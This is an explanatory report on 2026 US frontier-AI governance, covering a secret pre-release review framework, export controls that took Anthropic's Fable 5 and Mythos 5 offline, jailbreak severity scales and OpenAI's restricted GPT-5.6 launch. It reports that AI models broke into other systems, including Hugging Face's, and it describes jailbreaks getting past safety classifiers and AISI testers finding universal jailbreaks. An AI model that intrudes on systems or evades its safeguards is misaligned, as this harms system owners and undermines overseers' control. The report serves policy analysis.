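Axios reports that during the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration, not only the NSA, would carry out the review. Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to their finished form as possible, which makes the results more relevant to what users will get but leaves less time for changes.

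The most surprising reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. If this means the developer's own staff, it goes well beyond anything in the order. Developers use new models in-house before release, and this has already caused harm. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models, including one that was unreleased, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Limiting internal use would address that risk for up to 30 days, but not during the months of development before that. It would also hinder a company that relies on its newest model for its own research. It is unclear how strict the limit is.

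### The requests for publication and the reasons for refusing

The order requires classification only for the test. It has no provision for keeping the framework secret or for publishing it. When reporters asked in early August why the White House would not release the framework, an unnamed official replied that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reported the remark, which Protect Democracy quotes in its filing. For its article *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Semafor asked the White House for its reasons but got no answer. The White House had told the companies at the meeting that it would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

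Critics with different views of regulation objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling", according to Forlini. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach.

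In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported their letter. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers because smaller and open-source companies had mostly not taken part in the discussions.

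Secrecy also undermines the scheme, which is voluntary and works only if developers opt in. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining.

Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without congressional oversight. The order itself does not give officials that power. In a declaration supporting the suit, California state senator Josh Becker argues that the state's legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

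The government gave its legal grounds on 30 October, when it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the court documents by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the 2015 law on sharing cyber information protects the document, and that parts of it reflect confidential advice within the executive branch. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

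The national security claim seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, because the exemption the government relies on covers properly classified material. Perhaps officials classified the framework later, or the remark was careless. Some of the text may well describe the test or the security of the place where officials keep the models. But the government says it cannot separate any part for release, and it is hard to see how publishing, say, the length of the review or a company's right to contest a decision would cause harm.

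The case for withholding another 28 of the records is stronger. These are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists the companies submitted. If the names were published, attackers would know whose accounts to steal.

The descriptions of these messages suggest that "joint selection" means the developer proposes customers and the government clears them. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so the government was clearing partners before it had settled the rules for doing so.

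### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed knows what the threshold is or which models have passed it. The government may have to keep the threshold secret, but publishing a list of covered models would not reveal it.

The order limits the period of access to 30 days, but the length of the review is still uncertain. The order does not specify whether officials can ask for more time, when the period begins if a developer changes the model partway through, or whether a company may go ahead if the review is unfinished. It is also unclear how the reported request for nearly finished models fits with a review that is supposed to happen before even the trusted partners get access.

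The order provides no appeal for a developer that disagrees with the NSA about coverage, or for an organisation that the government won't clear as a partner. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could leave the scheme, though this would somewhat strain its relations with Washington, but a hospital or foreign bank denied early access would have no similar option.

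It is unclear whether developers may share a model with foreign governments during the review, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Protect Democracy describes the 30 days as a period of exclusive access, but the order does not use the word "exclusive". If the framework does make access exclusive, the UK's AISI could not test American models until US officials had finished with them.

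### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for all AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX, another Musk company. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign. Trump posted the two-page accord, including a page of signatures, on social media the same day.

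The accord covers how companies control their own models and includes little about who gets access to them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, and make sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

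Disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had broken into other systems during tests clearly prompted the accord's passage on the subject. A review before release would not have caught these incidents, because they happened while the companies were still evaluating the models. The accord therefore covers a risk that Executive Order 14409 largely misses.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summed up the terms in much the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety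 and public trust also require working with the government and others.

The task force in Nguyen's title is the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched in early October under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord attached no penalty to this warning.

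On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Plans for board reviews are also due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

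The dates make it possible to check whether the companies have kept their promises, at least on hiring. Judging the audits will be harder, because the companies choose and pay their own auditors, who will start up to a month before any audit standards are agreed.

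## The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two models Anthropic had launched that week, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for every user the same evening, and the controls lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export control powers against a particular frontier model. In April, officials had only objected in private to Anthropic's plans, and the executive order had only invited developers to cooperate, but the June controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a model the public was already using.

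### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. The classifiers should always block the first, which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. They also block the second, which includes developing exploits and breaking into networks to test their security, because Anthropic could not yet tell professionals from criminals. The third includes finding flaws that other models can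 already find. The classifiers allow some work in this category and block much of the rest. They should allow the fourth, which includes debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters deliberately refuse so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of this margin, a user can get past the filters without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says this happened in June.

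Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and private groups helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks.

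### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on the finding and on contact between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. Amazon's role was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

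The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios much the same. Anthropic's statement that day did not mention such a request, and said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

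The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. It barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

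Even a passport check at login would not have kept all foreign nationals from using the models. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build them into their own products and internal tools, so a foreign employee or contractor may use one without ever opening an Anthropic account. Transformer argues that officials knew this and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. This supports Transformer's reading, because it is a reason to keep the model from everybody, though export law is an odd way to do that.

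Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that it covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies.

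The version with fewer safeguards thus returned first. That makes sense if the danger lies in who uses a model, since Anthropic and the government knew who these users were. Control over access also moved from Anthropic to the government. In April Anthropic had picked its partners and officials could only complain, but in late June an organisation had to be listed in an annex to a letter from the Commerce Secretary to use the model.

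Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It did not reopen Mythos 5 to all of its earlier partners, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the rest of Glasswing's members, in the US and abroad. No export rule now required this coordination, so the government still had some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after lifting the controls.

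### A licence requirement by letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which American technology needs a licence to go abroad. It normally does this through published rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no period for public comment.

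Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are private and often come before a public rule. Just Security found the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it applied to every foreigner in the world rather than a few named buyers.

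HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply through BIS's online portal. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it, and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

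The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, since the engineer can take the knowledge home. The rule exempts permanent residents but not people on work visas. Rozenshtein notes that the order could therefore have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

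The decision was subject to few procedural checks. In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the letter or needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). Appeals against BIS decisions usually go to the Under Secretary, who in this case was Kessler himself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the bureau's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

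The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a startup that makes AI software for litigation, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June over its loss of access to Fable 5. Legion had built its product on the model and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says that the company accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

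### Whether using a model counts as an export

As legal grounds, Commerce cited both a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on items at risk of ending up with foreign military intelligence.

The second ground does not fit the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported hacking abilities give the underlying concern a factual basis, but the firm knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that regulation.

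A more basic difficulty is that users never receive the model. They send questions to the developer's servers, where the weights stay, and get answers back. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Handing over the weights would probably qualify, but letting someone type questions into a website probably does not, because BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

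One possible reply from Commerce is that access to a model gives away the technology slowly. A foreign rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. Harvard Law Review disputes this by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. If that laborious process doesn't count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either.

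The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers are controlled technology, because export law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This is the better argument, since users do receive the answers, but it supports a narrower order that controls only dangerous answers. It would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers. The letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

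The controls also raise a free-speech problem. Export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, partly to protect the free exchange of information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that computer code is speech under the First Amendment. It objects to these controls for the same reason. Legion's complaint also argues that the models are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. The encryption precedent is of limited help because it concerned people who wanted to publish code, while Anthropic has never published its models' code or weights and sells access to a service. Users have an interest in receiving the models' answers, but that is a newer claim.

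None of this makes the order plainly illegal. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking tools, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the details later. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The order seems hardest to justify for users inside the United States, because applying it to them depends entirely on treating access as a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. That made a court ruling on this point less likely, so the next developer to get such a letter may have no clearer idea of whether it is valid.

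### How serious the jailbreak was

The letter left unclear what the danger was. According to Gizmodo, it cited military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy. The government's factual case comes mostly from later statements by officials and their allies. Sacks claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. He told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he said this was CAISI's job.

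Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on weaker models. It says that three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work, which the filters block as a safety margin, and to none of the abilities that set the Mythos models apart.

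Anthropic ran these tests itself and had the most to gain from the result. But the comparison models were already in public use, so Amazon or CAISI could easily have repeated the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic's view in an open letter to Lutnick. If Anthropic is right, China had its own model with this particular ability, so the controls could not have kept the ability from China.

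The tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and officials may have feared what someone else could obtain by developing the method further. On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic had also said that no developer's safeguards were strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Officials had good reason to be alarmed when one of Anthropic's largest investors then told them that the new safeguards had failed. It is harder to justify imposing a worldwide shutdown without a written explanation, or continuing it for more than two weeks after the comparison with other models had become easy to check.

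CAISI's reported view is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's account. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and it may leave out reservations. But if CAISI thought that well of the original safeguards, its assessment is a strange basis for a recall.

Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that White House officials for a time told Anthropic to make Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak before they would approve its return. Security experts said current technology does not allow this. Anthropic had already warned that recalling a model for every narrow jailbreak would stop new releases by all frontier developers.

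### The charge of retaliation

Many observers suspected that the administration was using the jailbreak to punish Anthropic. The two had already quarrelled over a Pentagon contract term that allowed use for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In February and March the government told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, labelled it a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

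A federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down that designation on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin's ruling that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate". The ruling shows that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic, citing national security, a few months before the June letter. But the case concerned measures by Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Commerce sent the letter under a different law, so the ruling can't prove anything about that department's motives.

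Some of the evidence dates from June, when Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote that each passing day showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* repeats a complaint, reported by Axios, that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between itself and the administration, which has no bearing on whether a filter works.

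There is also a fair amount of evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money if Anthropic does. Sacks and the official who spoke to Axios said the administration asked for a voluntary fix before it gave an order. Commerce restored access for more than 100 organisations after two weeks, which would be an unlikely step if it wanted to ruin the company. On the same day, OpenAI limited the launch of its own new models at the government's request. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of the administration denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

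The public evidence is consistent with officials being sincerely alarmed and acting more harshly because the alarm concerned Anthropic. It does not establish that motive, and it is also consistent with haste. Just Security suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other developers' models might have the same weakness.

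### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques, and it falls short of the perfect resistance that the White House had reportedly demanded.

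Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that security professionals had already complained about the original filters, so the people who defend systems bear much of the burden. By Anthropic's account, they get little in return, because the new classifier blocks routine defensive work that weaker models will still do. The classifier's main use may have been to give the Commerce Department a reason to lift the controls.

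On 30 June Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government. First, before the general release of any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier and wider access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the government's testers. Second, it will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order set up. Third, it will provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fourth, it will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

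Anthropic said the commitments combined nearly two years of existing cooperation with new proposals. It did not describe them as conditions for lifting the controls and attached no deadlines or penalties. They still go further than the executive order's invitation, because Anthropic has publicly promised to share its models.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as a licensing agency would. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said the letter was exactly the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The letter did not violate the order, which left Commerce's other powers intact, but that distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding when to launch. Kessler made much the same point in July, when a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward voluntarily.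 According to S&P Global, he answered that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its developer skips the order's procedure.

More developers may well join a voluntary arrangement if it is backed by that threat. But the arrangement has no published standard for when the government will act. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that the same bureau allows sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

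Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop a release. In an essay that same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving them this power over models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. On 12 June, the company complained that Commerce had not followed a transparent statutory process. When it regained its models, it asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

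### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. One side spoke of a cyber weapon and the other of a minor finding. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
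|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with existing tools, to the point of speeding up experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or easy to find |

The total puts the jailbreak into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the result, but they may raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example when a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

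Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already does. By the same logic, if weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 going offline would be rated CJS-0.

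That result depends on who chooses the comparison. A developer that wants a low score can look hard for another model with the same ability. The score for the same behaviour also falls as public models improve, even though the behaviour could do as much harm as before. The draft also does not specify who settles disagreements. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to the findings of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several frontier developers, but contest how severe the problems are, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act.

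*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes giving the job to the government. CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. They would then rate each jailbreak on four measures similar to Anthropic's and match the response to the rating, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. Had this process existed in June, CAISI and the NSA, rather than Anthropic, would have made the comparison with other models, and they would have done so before Commerce sent its letter.

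The industry has moved faster, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for rating ordinary software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. The newer proposal has the Forum behind it, including OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners. It is still a proposal from developers, and Commerce does not have to consult any jailbreak rating before it sends another letter.

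## OpenAI's GPT-5.6: a release limited at the government's request

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had planned to launch the model publicly that day, but the White House asked it not to. No law required OpenAI to agree. The case is now central to the debate over whether the US licenses frontier models in practice while denying it.

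### From a public launch to approved customers

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and that, at the government's request, it was starting with a few chosen partners, whose names it had given to officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a social media post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened with "Bad news" and said that the preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on".

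The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. In April, officials had objected to wider access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had already decided not to offer that model to the public.

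OpenAI's announcement and Altman's messages to staff differ on how much say the government had. The announcement's reference to sharing names with officials could mean only that OpenAI kept them informed. In a staff memo reported by The Information, however, Altman described officials as "approving access customer by customer" throughout the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the participants. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected them to approve each customer.

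The government's records are consistent with the memo. The earliest withheld message about cleared partners dates from 25 June, the day before the preview began. But it could also be about Mythos 5, which returned to selected organisations on 26 June.

OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware cites a source who said the US government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI said it agreed to the preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This implies that the company expected a public launch on 26 June to go worse, and suggests that it did feel constrained.

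OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It wanted a repeatable process under the executive order. OpenAI did not object to government evaluation itself. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites a Politico report from early June in which an OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

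Officials had some reason to treat GPT-5.6 like the Mythos models. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the exploit tests in Epoch AI's index, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol also completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI judged Sol less dangerous than those results might suggest. It rated the model High, the lower of the two relevant levels in its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can build working exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests on widely used software, including web browsers, Sol found flaws and built parts of exploits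 but never a complete one.

### The disputed green light

On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, quotes a White House official who objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

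OpenAI, however, said it had received a green light from government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The White House may be right that the law required no permission, but OpenAI evidently waited for some signal before it launched.

OpenAI released the models to the public 13 days later than it had planned. Altman said in a television interview that the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what the changes were, so it is impossible to tell whether the delay made the release safer.

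### What the government tested

According to Axios' source, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. CAISI does not appear to have published its results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the public launch, describes outside tests of the model's hacking ability by the security company Irregular and the UK's AISI, but none by CAISI. The contents page of the GPT-5.5 card does list a CAISI evaluation.

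CAISI can publish such work quickly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, came out on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, and covers both hacking ability and safeguards. For GPT-5.6, the public does not know whether CAISI measured what the model could do without its safeguards, how well the safeguards worked, or both. The public also does not know whether the NSA took part. The executive order's classified test was not due until 1 August, so officials may not have had a finished version to use.

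CAISI may also not have been well prepared. Dean W. Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on 26 June that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period since Mythos Preview. Ball adds in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired a new head of the centre, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment.

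The British results make the missing American ones more important. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and had cut the success rate of the best one it found from 10% to zero. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

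Less than four weeks before GPT-5.6's public launch, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow. The cases differ because AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, which a real attacker could not, and OpenAI had been fixing problems before the launch. Officials may also have known something about Amazon's method that made it more worrying. But they have not published a standard or their test results, so outsiders cannot check whether they treated the two companies alike.

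### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

OpenAI says its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did go through a US review. The company began releasing it on 3 September, starting with business users. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

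If Brockman is right, a model above the Critical threshold needed no changes, even though two months earlier a model below it had needed many. OpenAI may have learned what officials wanted. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother", and both versions of Astra block access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Even so, the contrast makes it hard to tell what the government requires.

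It is not clear how much the review delayed Astra. Altman said the release had taken longer than hoped, but *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a pause about a month before release, after the model triggered safety protocols. The government's framework is dated 31 July, 34 days before the release. A full 30-day review could therefore have happened mostly during the pause and added little or no delay.

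OpenAI still holds models back on its own initiative. In late September it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

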